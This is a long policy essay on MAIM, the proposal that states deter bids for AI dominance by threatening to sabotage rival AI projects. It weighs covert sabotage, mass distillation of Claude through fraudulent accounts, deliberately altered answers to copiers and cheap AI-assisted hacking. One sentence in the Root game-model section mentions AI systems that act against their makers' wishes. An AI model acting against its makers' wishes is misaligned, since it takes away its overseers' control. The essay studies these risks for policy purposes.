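Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the paper was predicting MAIM or recommending it. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks, but they do recommend keeping AI projects open to attack so that the deterrent lasts. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later separated the prediction from the recommendation. He assumed for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, and broke the prediction into three premises, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence:

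1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI. Delaney gives this about 70 per cent.
2. If so, China will take action against American AI projects. He gives this about 60 per cent, and counts it as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months.
3. If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He again says about 60 per cent.

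Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or roughly 25 per cent. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent.

*We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. This shows alarm at a senior level, but a government can worry about its infrastructure without expecting to lose its place as a great power. Delaney himself notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

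Delaney's 25 per cent mostly measures the chance that sabotage happens and the United States then yields, not the chance that threats alone will work. His second premise requires attacks that cause a real delay, so a threat that worked without an attack would not count. He does recognise that the United States might decide not to race, at least visibly, if it expected to be attacked and then to give in. The same numbers imply about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States does not back down.

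Whether states *should* want MAIM depends on how one weighs the possible outcomes. Delaney compares three: a MAIM crisis that ends in nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not stop. Someone who thinks AI will be very hard to control without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger, or who does not want China to share power over the future, might prefer to do without MAIM.

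Delaney suggests that those who favour MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and stop it without missiles. Hendrycks also thought that trying to secure AI companies against a superpower's spies would take many years and make the situation less stable. But he, Schmidt and Wang also want the files containing the most capable models strongly protected from terrorists and other rogue actors. Companies would therefore need security good enough to keep out criminals but weak enough to let in a rival's intelligence service, which could then steal the model instead of sabotaging it.

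## Whether those threats would become a secret contest

An intelligence service that has broken into a rival's AI company can copy the research, watch the project's progress or quietly spoil its training runs. It doesn't have to announce any of this, and it would usually do worse if it did. MAIM asks for something more, because states also have to use their ability to interfere as a warning. One argument against the proposal is that the warnings would mostly fail, leaving only the secret interference. It has four premises:

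1. States will prefer covert ways of interfering with a rival's AI, because these carry the least risk of escalation.
2. A state that proves it has a specific way into a rival's systems will usually lose it.
3. A developer can easily mistake covert damage for an ordinary failure.
4. A threat deters only if the rival expects sabotage when it crosses a line and safety when it does not.

If all four are true, a government planning a bid for dominance would rarely know whether its rivals could stop it or what would persuade them to leave it alone. It would have little reason to give up the bid but good reason to hunt for spies, hide its progress and interfere with its rivals in turn, which is an intelligence contest as Rovner defines it.

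The first and third premises come largely from Hendrycks and colleagues, who want the mildest attacks that work and point out that a developer may mistake sabotage for bad luck. The second is Gartzke and Lindsay's cyber commitment problem, and the fourth comes from Schelling. The conclusion is an inference from all four. None of these writers draws it, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe the opposite.

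### Starting with the mildest attacks

Delaney lists what China might do to an American AI project, from cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes and nuclear detonations, and thinks the likelihood falls steeply as the severity rises. Governments already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, but bombing another great power's civilian data centres would go far beyond anything they now accept.

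The risk of retaliation also gives China a reason to keep any attacks secret. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration declared in 2018 that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney see this as a reason to doubt that China would carry out its threats at all, but China could also keep its attacks small and deniable.

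Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, takes a similar view in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Mueller is certain that some attacks on AI projects would be too subtle or limited to bring much risk of a nuclear response. He also thinks that threats of retaliation will do little to deter attackers who expect to stay hidden. Threatening the attacker's own AI projects may not help either, because a country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker programme to ruin the leader's. However, he adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

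Some evidence from wargames counts against the first premise. In Intelligence Rising, players play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes turned to military action to stop the leader from deploying it. People are probably more willing to start a war in a board game than in real life. But Hendrycks and Khoja also think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

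Quiet sabotage takes time to prepare, so a government that thought it had only weeks left might not wait for it. The premise is therefore less convincing in the crisis that MAIM is supposed to prevent than in the years of competition before anyone gets close to superintelligence.

A government might also choose not to sabotage rival projects. Mueller suggests that China could let the Americans reach AGI first and concentrate on putting the technology to better use. Sabotaging American projects would undermine that strategy, and China would mainly want to steal from them.

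### What a saboteur can afford to show

The cyber commitment problem is worst when a state has only one way into a project. Many AI companies still have poor security, so a state might have a dozen ways in and could give one up to show that its threat is credible.

AI may make such access easier to replace. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what cyber operations achieve strategically, and that AI will ease that shortage. This is a good reason not to assume that the poor record of cyber coercion will continue. A state that could quickly find new ways into a rival's systems would lose less by revealing an old one. But the rival could use similar AI to find and close them, and would presumably take the most care with the project it most wanted to protect.

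A state can reveal its missiles without losing the ability to use them, but missiles may not be able to stop a rival's AI progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that cyberattacks or conventional weapons could reach enough of a country's AI hardware to do so, because the hardware is spread across many sites and belongs to different organisations. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

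Mazarr's objection assumes that the attacker would need to destroy much of the country's AI industry. But a bid for dominance might depend on a few enormous data centres, and destroying those could delay it by months. The objection is therefore stronger against a plan to stop a country's AI development than against a plan to interrupt one project. Still, a state would have to choose between secret methods that it can't easily show and open ones that it may be afraid to use.

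### Accident or attack

James Fearon, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, expects AGI to speed up intrusions into military systems. The victim might not know whether an enemy had got in, so when something broke, officers would have to work out whether an enemy or their own mistake was to blame. An AI developer whose training run failed would face the same problem.

MIRI casts doubt on the third premise by pointing out that developers track a model's performance closely during the first and longest stage of training, so they would plausibly notice interference long before the end. But they could notice that a run has gone wrong without knowing why. The saboteur also faces Mueller's trade-off, because a small disturbance may pass for bad luck but won't do much damage, and a ruined project will bring a thorough investigation. Covert sabotage is therefore most likely to stay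 ambiguous when it only slows a rival down.

Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then hesitate to trust its own AI with military work, which would make it harder to turn a lead in AI into dominance. This tactic comes closer to working as a threat than most covert sabotage, since engineers would struggle to prove that no flaw existed. It also fits Rovner's idea of an information duel.

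Such doubts might help keep the peace. Fearon suggests that if both sides distrusted their own systems about equally, both would become a little more reluctant to start a military operation. This reluctance would not depend on anyone issuing a clear threat. The same distrust would not necessarily restrain AI development, because a government that distrusted its models could decide to build better ones.

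### Why restraint has to look safer

Under the fourth premise, frightening a rival is not enough. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to a state. A more restrained project, which stops short of fully autonomous AI research, is worth 60 if it succeeds. Either costs 20, whether or not it succeeds. If r is the risk of failure when the state races and s is the risk when it holds back, the two choices are worth:

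- Racing: 100(1 − r) − 20
- Restraint: 60(1 − s) − 20

The state's decision depends on what it believes about those risks.

| What the state believes | Risk if it races | Risk if it holds back | Value of racing | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals mostly sabotage bids for dominance | 50% | 10% | 30 | 34 |
| Rivals sabotage any large AI project | 50% | 50% | 30 | 10 |
| Failures are accidents | 10% | 10% | 70 | 34 |

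The threat deters only in the first case. In the second, the state is just as afraid that its bid will fail, but it races anyway because holding back wouldn't protect it. In the third, sabotage may be going on, but the state doesn't believe in it.

Restraint is the better choice when r is greater than 0.4 + 0.6s. If a restrained project has a 10 per cent risk of failure, the risk to a racing project must be above 46 per cent. If the restrained project's risk is 50 per cent, the racing project's must be above 70 per cent. Every attack on a restrained project therefore weakens the threat against racing.

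The state in the example does not need to know who would attack it. Hidden sabotage could even lead it to expect more sabotage. Suppose the state knows that ordinary failures ruin 10 per cent of projects, and sees a 50 per cent chance that someone is sabotaging bids for dominance, which would raise the failure rate to 50 per cent. One failed bid would raise its suspicion to 83 per cent, and a second to 96 per cent. It will hold back once it is more than 90 per cent sure, so two failures would be enough.

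In practice the lesson would take longer to learn, because nobody knows how often a new kind of project normally fails, and engineers expect new methods to go wrong.

The failed bids are also not evidence of how rivals would treat restrained projects. To justify holding back, a state that is certain that racing carries a 50 per cent risk must still be more than 83 per cent confident that restraint would lower its risk to 10 per cent, if the alternative is that its rivals sabotage everyone. It might get that confidence if its own earlier projects had run without unusual trouble. But it would have to assume that its rivals were deliberately sparing those projects and would keep doing so as its AI improved.

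Making a threat more believable can also make it harder to promise safety. Mueller cites the political scientist Reid Pauly, who calls this general difficulty the "assurance dilemma". If a rival has built the means to wreck an AI project and shown that it is willing to use them, the developer has more reason to fear an attack no matter what the developer does.

### How much a state has to give up

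Mueller, Mazarr and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman made another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a state would have little reason to give in, because halting AI development would hurt it about as much as suffering the attack. It would lose the programme either way.

In the example, if the rival demanded that the state give up AI entirely, and doing so was worth nothing to the state, racing would remain the better choice until its risk of failure passed 80 per cent. But MAIM's demand is narrower, so a state that complied could keep developing AI in other ways.

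It would still have to trust its rival to hold back too. If the United States suspects that China is racing in secret, American restraint becomes much less attractive. In the first case in the table, restraint beats racing only if a restrained project is worth more than about 56. A modest fear of falling behind could reduce that value from 60 to 55, and the threat would stop working.

MIRI questions whether the threat of sabotage is potent enough to deter a government. If sabotage can only delay a project, a government that expects lasting dominance from it may accept the delay. But MIRI also says that leaders are often averse to risk and might not gamble an enormous investment on a project that would probably fail.

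### Sabotage as routine policy

The fourth premise also depends on saboteurs leaving restrained projects alone, which they may have little reason to do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the competition between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation brings the most economic growth, and both sides would gain more from it than from mutual sabotage. But each side does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

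A different set of invented payoffs shows how this can happen. Suppose that each country gains 5 a year if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, the saboteur gains 6 and the victim 1. Each country then gains more by choosing sabotage, whether its rival is peaceful (6 instead of 5) or is also committing sabotage (2 instead of 1). Both therefore choose sabotage and end up with 2 instead of 5.

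In this equilibrium the two countries actually sabotage each other, whereas under MAIM they would hold sabotage in reserve and use it only against a bid for dominance. A country that gains by slowing its rival also has a reason to interfere with the rival's restrained projects, which leads to the second case in the table.

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation possible because each player can punish the other later, but secrecy weakens this threat. In the invented game, suppose there is an even chance each year that the race will end, and that a country that catches its rival never cooperates again. A year of sabotage gains the saboteur 1. If the victim finds out, the saboteur can expect to lose 3 in future cooperation, so sabotage is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below one in three. The chance could easily be that low for attacks that look like accidents.

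Later versions of Root's model add repeated play, "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition less stable. The last version is more hopeful because it adds dangers to both countries that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or systems that act against their makers' wishes, and these could make cooperation worthwhile. The model shows that routine sabotage can be a rational policy for both countries, but not that governments will follow it, since the result depends on payoffs that nobody can measure.

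MIRI's account of tabletop exercises describes much the same outcome. In the exercises, including one based on AI 2027 (a scenario of rapid AI progress), players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both countries kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI's writer had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop AI development in a game, but acknowledged that the sample was limited. These exercises are probably the closest thing to a direct test of the collapse argument, and the results favour it. But the players knew they were in an exercise, and the account doesn't give the number of games or the rules for how much damage sabotage could do.

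### Telling a bid for dominance from ordinary work

Even a government that wanted to spare restrained projects would have to recognise them. In the article on observability for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold worries that American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. He also worries that they might miss a new method that let China leap ahead.

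Arnold thinks Hendrycks and colleagues rely too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres, which outsiders can observe fairly well. Better algorithms can matter as much and are far harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, with much less infrastructure than the leading American models needed, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. According to another chapter in the Perry World House volume, outsiders probably cannot tell from what they see of a data centre whether its work is civilian or military, or whether it is authorised.

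Autonomous research may also arrive gradually. As MIRI points out, each new model gives human researchers a little more help, and developers can improve a model considerably after its initial training. Like the child in Schelling's story who edges into the water, a company could hand AI research over to its models one task at a time without taking any step that clearly justified an attack.

In the example, a few mistakes are enough to make the deterrent fail. Suppose a rival wants to sabotage only projects racing for dominance but misidentifies one project in ten, so it attacks some restrained projects and spares some racing ones. The risk of racing falls from 50 to 46 per cent and the risk of restraint rises from 10 to 14. Racing is then worth 34 and restraint about 32, which makes racing the better choice. With these numbers, the threat fails once the rival is wrong more than about 6 per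 cent of the time.

More effective sabotage would leave much more room for error in identifying projects. If an attack raised a project's risk of failure to 80 per cent, the threat would keep working until the rival misidentified about 30 per cent of projects. Whether the threat works therefore depends heavily on how easy AI projects are to wreck. Hendrycks and Khoja think these projects are currently very vulnerable, while MIRI expects sabotage mostly to delay them.

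The two sides would also fight over the error rate. Arnold argues that China would have good reason to spread false information that made its AI look less advanced, to help it avoid sabotage. The United States would have the same incentive. Each would also look harder for the other's spies, including those whose reports might have shown that a project was harmless. MAIM would then give governments a reason to conceal the information they must share for it to work.

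Fear can make the mistakes more dangerous. Arnold describes a government that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough. The government knows that its rival may expect an attack and strike first, and the rival is aware that it knows this. If the government waits for better evidence, it could lose everything. Two governments in this position might not remain in a quiet contest for long.

### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

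In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja complained that many of their critics had judged MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney, for example, had listed seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation reliable, including that a government can see an attack coming, tell who launched it and expect enough of its own weapons to survive to hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM, which relies on disrupting projects early, needs neither retaliation nor attribution.

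This answers two of the objections, but a government planning a bid for dominance still has to believe that an attack against it would succeed and that it could avoid one by holding back.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying exactly how devastating it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja note that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. They also compare MAIM to law, where words such as "reasonable" influence people's behaviour without a precise definition. Delaney adds that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if NATO countries never responded. Mueller sees a further advantage in vagueness,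 since a state that announces an exact line tells its rival how close it can safely go.

Deterrence doesn't require an exact line, but in each of these cases the target knows how to stay safe. A country can leave the power grid alone, and a Russian pilot can stay out of NATO airspace. By contrast, a company that makes its AI a little better at research may not know whether it has moved towards danger. The grid example is also weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks, because China reportedly kept its access to American infrastructure for a possible war over Taiwan and may not have wanted to use it yet.

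RUSI's *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world* recommends balancing ambiguity with credible signals about red lines. For MAIM, a useful signal would have to show which projects were safe and which were dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja propose continuing talks in which states explain how they would respond to particular developments. Such talks could reduce the uncertainty considerably if the two governments believed each other.

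### Using sabotage to send a message

Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer to the collapse argument is that states can escalate beyond the secret contest. They imagine a government that pursues superintelligence at any cost. Its rivals respond with increasingly severe interventions to signal their alarm and their willingness to go further. The government has to spend money on defences instead of research. If it ignores the warnings, the others have clear evidence of its intentions. Delaney likewise expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time for negotiations before anyone fired a missile.

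In Geneva, the Americans understood a Chinese official to be using intrusions they had already discovered as a warning about Taiwan. A state could similarly use quiet sabotage to begin bargaining, by waiting until the target noticed and then privately explaining what it wanted.

But making the message more open gives up some of the secrecy that made the early attacks safe. If the target clearly recognises an attack, it could retaliate, as Wildeford and Delaney fear.

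A target's response would also be hard to interpret. Hendrycks and Khoja treat heavy protection of an AI project, combined with a refusal to be open about it or to negotiate, as a sign of hostile intentions. But any company that found a saboteur in its systems would improve its security and might well reveal less about its work. Suppose China quietly disrupts an American project and the company responds by isolating its computers. Chinese officials can no longer see what the company is doing, so they may conclude that it has something to hide and that more sabotage is justified, even though the company was responding to their first attack.

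Some RAND researchers recommend stronger protection for AI projects to promote stability. Mazarr wants the United States and China to hide, disperse and defend their AI projects so that an attack would be unlikely to succeed, and to promise not to attack each other's. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour more resilient AI projects. Under MAIM, rivals might see these measures as preparation for a bid for dominance.

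Better defences might not stop quiet sabotage either. Mueller observes that making an attack less likely to succeed does little to deter it if trying takes almost no resources. An intelligence service could make many such attempts and need only one to work.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that many complaints about MAIM are really about racing to build superintelligence. They have a point, because governments would spy on each other's AI projects and misjudge them even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a policy of attacking early makes a misjudgement more harmful. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia. Mazarr acknowledges that his own proposal has a weakness, because the two countries don't trust each other enough for promises alone to settle the matter.

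Inspections could help either approach. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that fear of sabotage will push governments to accept inspections, gradually turning a dangerous contest into an agreement that states can check. In the example, reliable inspections would reduce the share of projects that rivals misidentify, making restraint safer. MIRI objects that the plan is circular, because a state would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than AI projects, which MIRI considers unprecedented and likely to meet resistance. Governments might also agree to inspections without any threat if they came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other, as in the last version of Root's model.

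### If no single moment decides the race

MAIM assumes that a state could gain a decisive advantage quickly enough for its rivals to feel they had to stop it. Mazarr doubts this because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to test discoveries, and factories would still have to make new products. Fearon thinks AGI would be unlikely to let a country escape nuclear retaliation, so even a large lead would give it limited power over another nuclear state.

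Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that autonomous research could turn a small lead into an enormous one within months. Mazarr accepts that a sudden, recognisable threshold would change his assessment. If he is right about gradual progress, governments would have fewer reasons for drastic sabotage and would find it harder to say what they were trying to deter, but ordinary spying would remain as useful as ever.

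Jon Lindsay is more sceptical still. His *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) put the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, defining AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every kind of thinking. He argued that computers don't care about anything, and that people still have to supply the judgement behind military decisions, including goals and values. Another year of rapid progress has made such a confident forecast harder to defend, but much of his argument is about what machines care about and would still hold if they became far more capable.

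He also criticised Henry Kissinger's last book, whose co-authors included Eric Schmidt, one of MAIM's authors. According to Lindsay, the book describes a world in which leaders can't trust even their best intelligence, but elsewhere describes machines that kill with very little uncertainty. He thought companies and defence officials had strong incentives to exaggerate what AI would do. He saw a precedent in cybersecurity, where warnings of catastrophic warfare had drawn attention away from espionage, which was duller and much more common.

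Lindsay writes in his essay that AI "just makes intelligence and covert action more complex". He doesn't discuss MAIM or argue that threats of sabotage would turn into a secret contest, though his work with Gartzke supplies one premise of that argument. If AGI never arrives, there will be no bid for dominance to deter, but intelligence services will still have reasons to break into AI companies, whose models may be valuable long before they are superhuman.

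## What states have done to rival AI projects so far

By early December 2026, there was plenty of public evidence that Chinese companies had been copying American AI models, but no state had been publicly shown to have sabotaged a rival's training run. This is roughly what Rovner's thesis predicts. The comparison is slightly skewed, though, because copying is easier to detect: it takes millions of requests that the model's owner can count, while good sabotage may leave no trace.

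### Copying a model by asking it questions

Most of the accusations concern distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same if it can ask the stronger model enough questions, without stealing the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

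In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June it made the same accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company, as Chen and Zhang reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Anthropic later counted over 151 million exchanges by the Alibaba operators between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or around 850 per account, far more than a person would type.

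By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI accused Moonshot of widespread copying, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The American government made its own accusations the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies named six companies and judged that they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" since at least late 2024. They described a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. When an American company blocks one route, the copiers' software switches to another. The agencies concluded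 that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and had made their models much quicker and cheaper to build.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a normal practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson did not address the fraudulent accounts. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder".

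The American companies have a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders cannot check most of the records behind them. The volume of requests is good evidence that somebody was copying automatically, but tying the accounts to a particular company is harder. The agencies also made at least one mistake, listing GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI did not release it until August 2025. The error doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason not to rely on every detail.

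Distillation fits Lindsay's idea of deception well, because the copier poses as an ordinary customer to get a company's answers. It fits a contest between states less well, because a government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered or even encouraged it, and the companies had strong commercial reasons of their own. Nobody has reported that the companies attached a demand to the copying.

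### Answers that are wrong on purpose

The American agencies advised companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspected a customer of distilling their models. The copier would then train its own model on worse answers without knowing which ones to throw away. This is counterintelligence by deception, and the best-documented plan for spoiling a rival's AI training. It is much milder than the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because the company would change only its own model's answers.

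Altering the answers that copiers receive also meets a requirement that MAIM struggles with, which is that rivals who hold back are safe. A Chinese company that stops copying American models is automatically safe from the altered answers. Because the agencies published their advice, copiers know about the practice but not which answers are altered, which is close to the combination that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

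So far it doesn't seem to have produced restraint. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies already had sophisticated ways of testing answers for tampering. Each side now has a reason to get better at deceiving the other, which fits the argument that MAIM would turn into a secret contest. However, the penalty here is only a somewhat worse model. A company that isn't deterred by that might still be deterred by the probable loss of an entire training run.

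The method also has a drawback for the Americans, because a company that mistakes an honest customer for someone copying its model will sell that customer bad answers.

### Keeping out criminals but not states

A spy inside an AI company could take much more than distillation provides, since distillation draws only on the answers a model gives customers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI technology. That July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

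RAND has published a five-level scale for how well a company protects its model weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 in December 2026, according to two people cited by the Financial Times, as relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

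This is close to what MAIM calls for, but few others seem to want companies to stay at that level. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that experts are urging stronger safeguards and more government oversight.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society which security improvements mattered most. The respondents' top priority was a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Other priorities included vetting staff who handle sensitive AI and having the government share classified warnings with companies. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security, and RAND asked its reviewers to check for resulting bias.

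If the United States followed this advice, it would be trying to deter the sabotage on which MAIM relies.

AI companies have to cooperate with their competitors to catch some of these operations, because people copying a model spread their requests among several providers, and each provider may see only a part that looks harmless. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore want AI companies to share information with one another and with the firms that host their models.

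### Why the lack of known sabotage proves little

Sabotage of a training run could stay out of the public record because the company's engineers might mistake it for an ordinary failure. Even if they recognised it, the company might keep quiet to avoid alarming investors or helping other attackers, and the government might classify what it knew.

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that states are sabotaging training runs and that they are not, and expects that 90 per cent of such campaigns would stay secret. The lack of a public case should then lower the probability of sabotage only from 50 to about 47 per cent:

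0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

If only half of these campaigns would stay secret, the probability would fall to 33 per cent. The lack of public reports is therefore better evidence against severe attacks, which are harder to hide, than against interference that delays a project by a few weeks.

A halted training run isn't evidence of sabotage. OpenAI paused some of its runs in August 2026 over cybersecurity concerns (Deutscher, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, 2026). Even when an intrusion is known, people can misjudge who was responsible. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) covers a breach at an AI company that turned out to involve another company's model rather than a foreign state.

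In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. If so, the public record will probably become even less informative.

### Threats in the open

By contrast, Iran's reported threat in 2026 against a data centre in the Gulf was ordinary coercion, much like a threat against an oil refinery. A government that threatens a building with missiles or drones can identify itself and name the target without weakening the threat, because the threat doesn't depend on secret access to a network. Such a threat need not concern AI. A data centre is expensive and hard to move, so a state can threaten it to gain leverage in a dispute about something else.

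China has also made an open threat over AI. Xinhua reported the commerce ministry's warning that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation. The ministry made the condition fairly clear but left the penalty vague. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) notes that the two countries were about to hold talks. Beijing did not need to mention hacking, because the United States already knows that China can restrict trade.

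These two cases suggest that governments pressure each other over AI or AI facilities with the same methods they use in other disputes. However, two cases are a small sample, and any public list would omit private threats.

### Cheap hacking and quick repairs

The cyber commitment problem rests partly on how scarce good accesses are, and AI could make the next one cheap.

The best evidence that AI makes hacking cheaper comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, without human help, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. But the institute had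 switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them some extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. The test therefore shows how easily AI can find a way in, but not how long it could stay there with engineers looking for it.

AI also helps less skilled attackers. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, describes how a Russian-aligned espionage campaign targeted more than 20 organisations and how a group of Chinese undergraduates produced tools for exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's underlying report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), finds that AI's help at every stage of an intrusion is more dangerous than its ability to write such tools. The report covers cases that the company caught, so it can't show how common such misuse is.

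Defenders have the same technology, and Anthropic tried to give them a head start. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

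Finding a flaw is also only the first step in repairing it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counted 217 flaws listed as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 listed as reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the rest may have been recent or minor.

More than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled. In August, more than 100 organisations joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft in an open letter warning that time to prepare for AI threats was short, as Sabin reported in *Tech giants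 warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (2026).

### What this does to the value of a threat

In the earlier example, an attack would do damage D = 100 with probability p = 0.8, and a rival that learned about the access would close it with probability q = 0.9. A threat that revealed the access was worth p(1 − q)D, or 8. That formula assumes that a state which loses its access cannot get another one in time. Let a be the chance that it can. The threat is then worth:

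p(1 − q + qa)D

The threat is worth about 15 if a is 0.1, and 44 if AI raises a to 0.5. Quicker repairs make little difference while new accesses remain this easy to find, since raising q to 0.98 with a still at 0.5 lowers the value only to about 41.

But defenders could also use AI to find the flaws the attacker planned to exploit next. If this reduced a to 0.05 while q was 0.98, the threat would be worth less than 6. The threat's value therefore depends on whether a state can keep finding ways into the project it wants to threaten.

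A deterrent threat may have to stand for years, so a single deadline doesn't describe it well. Suppose that each month a state without access has a chance f of gaining it, and a state with access has a chance m of losing it. In the long run, the state has access for a share f/(f + m) of the time. If the rival knows these rates but not whether the state has access today, a standing threat is worth pD times that share.

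| Who benefits from AI | Chance of gaining access each month (f) | Chance of losing it each month (m) | Share of time with access | Value of a standing threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 10% | 5% | 67% | 53 |
| Mostly attackers | 40% | 5% | 89% | 71 |
| Both equally | 40% | 20% | 67% | 53 |
| Mostly defenders | 10% | 20% | 33% | 27 |

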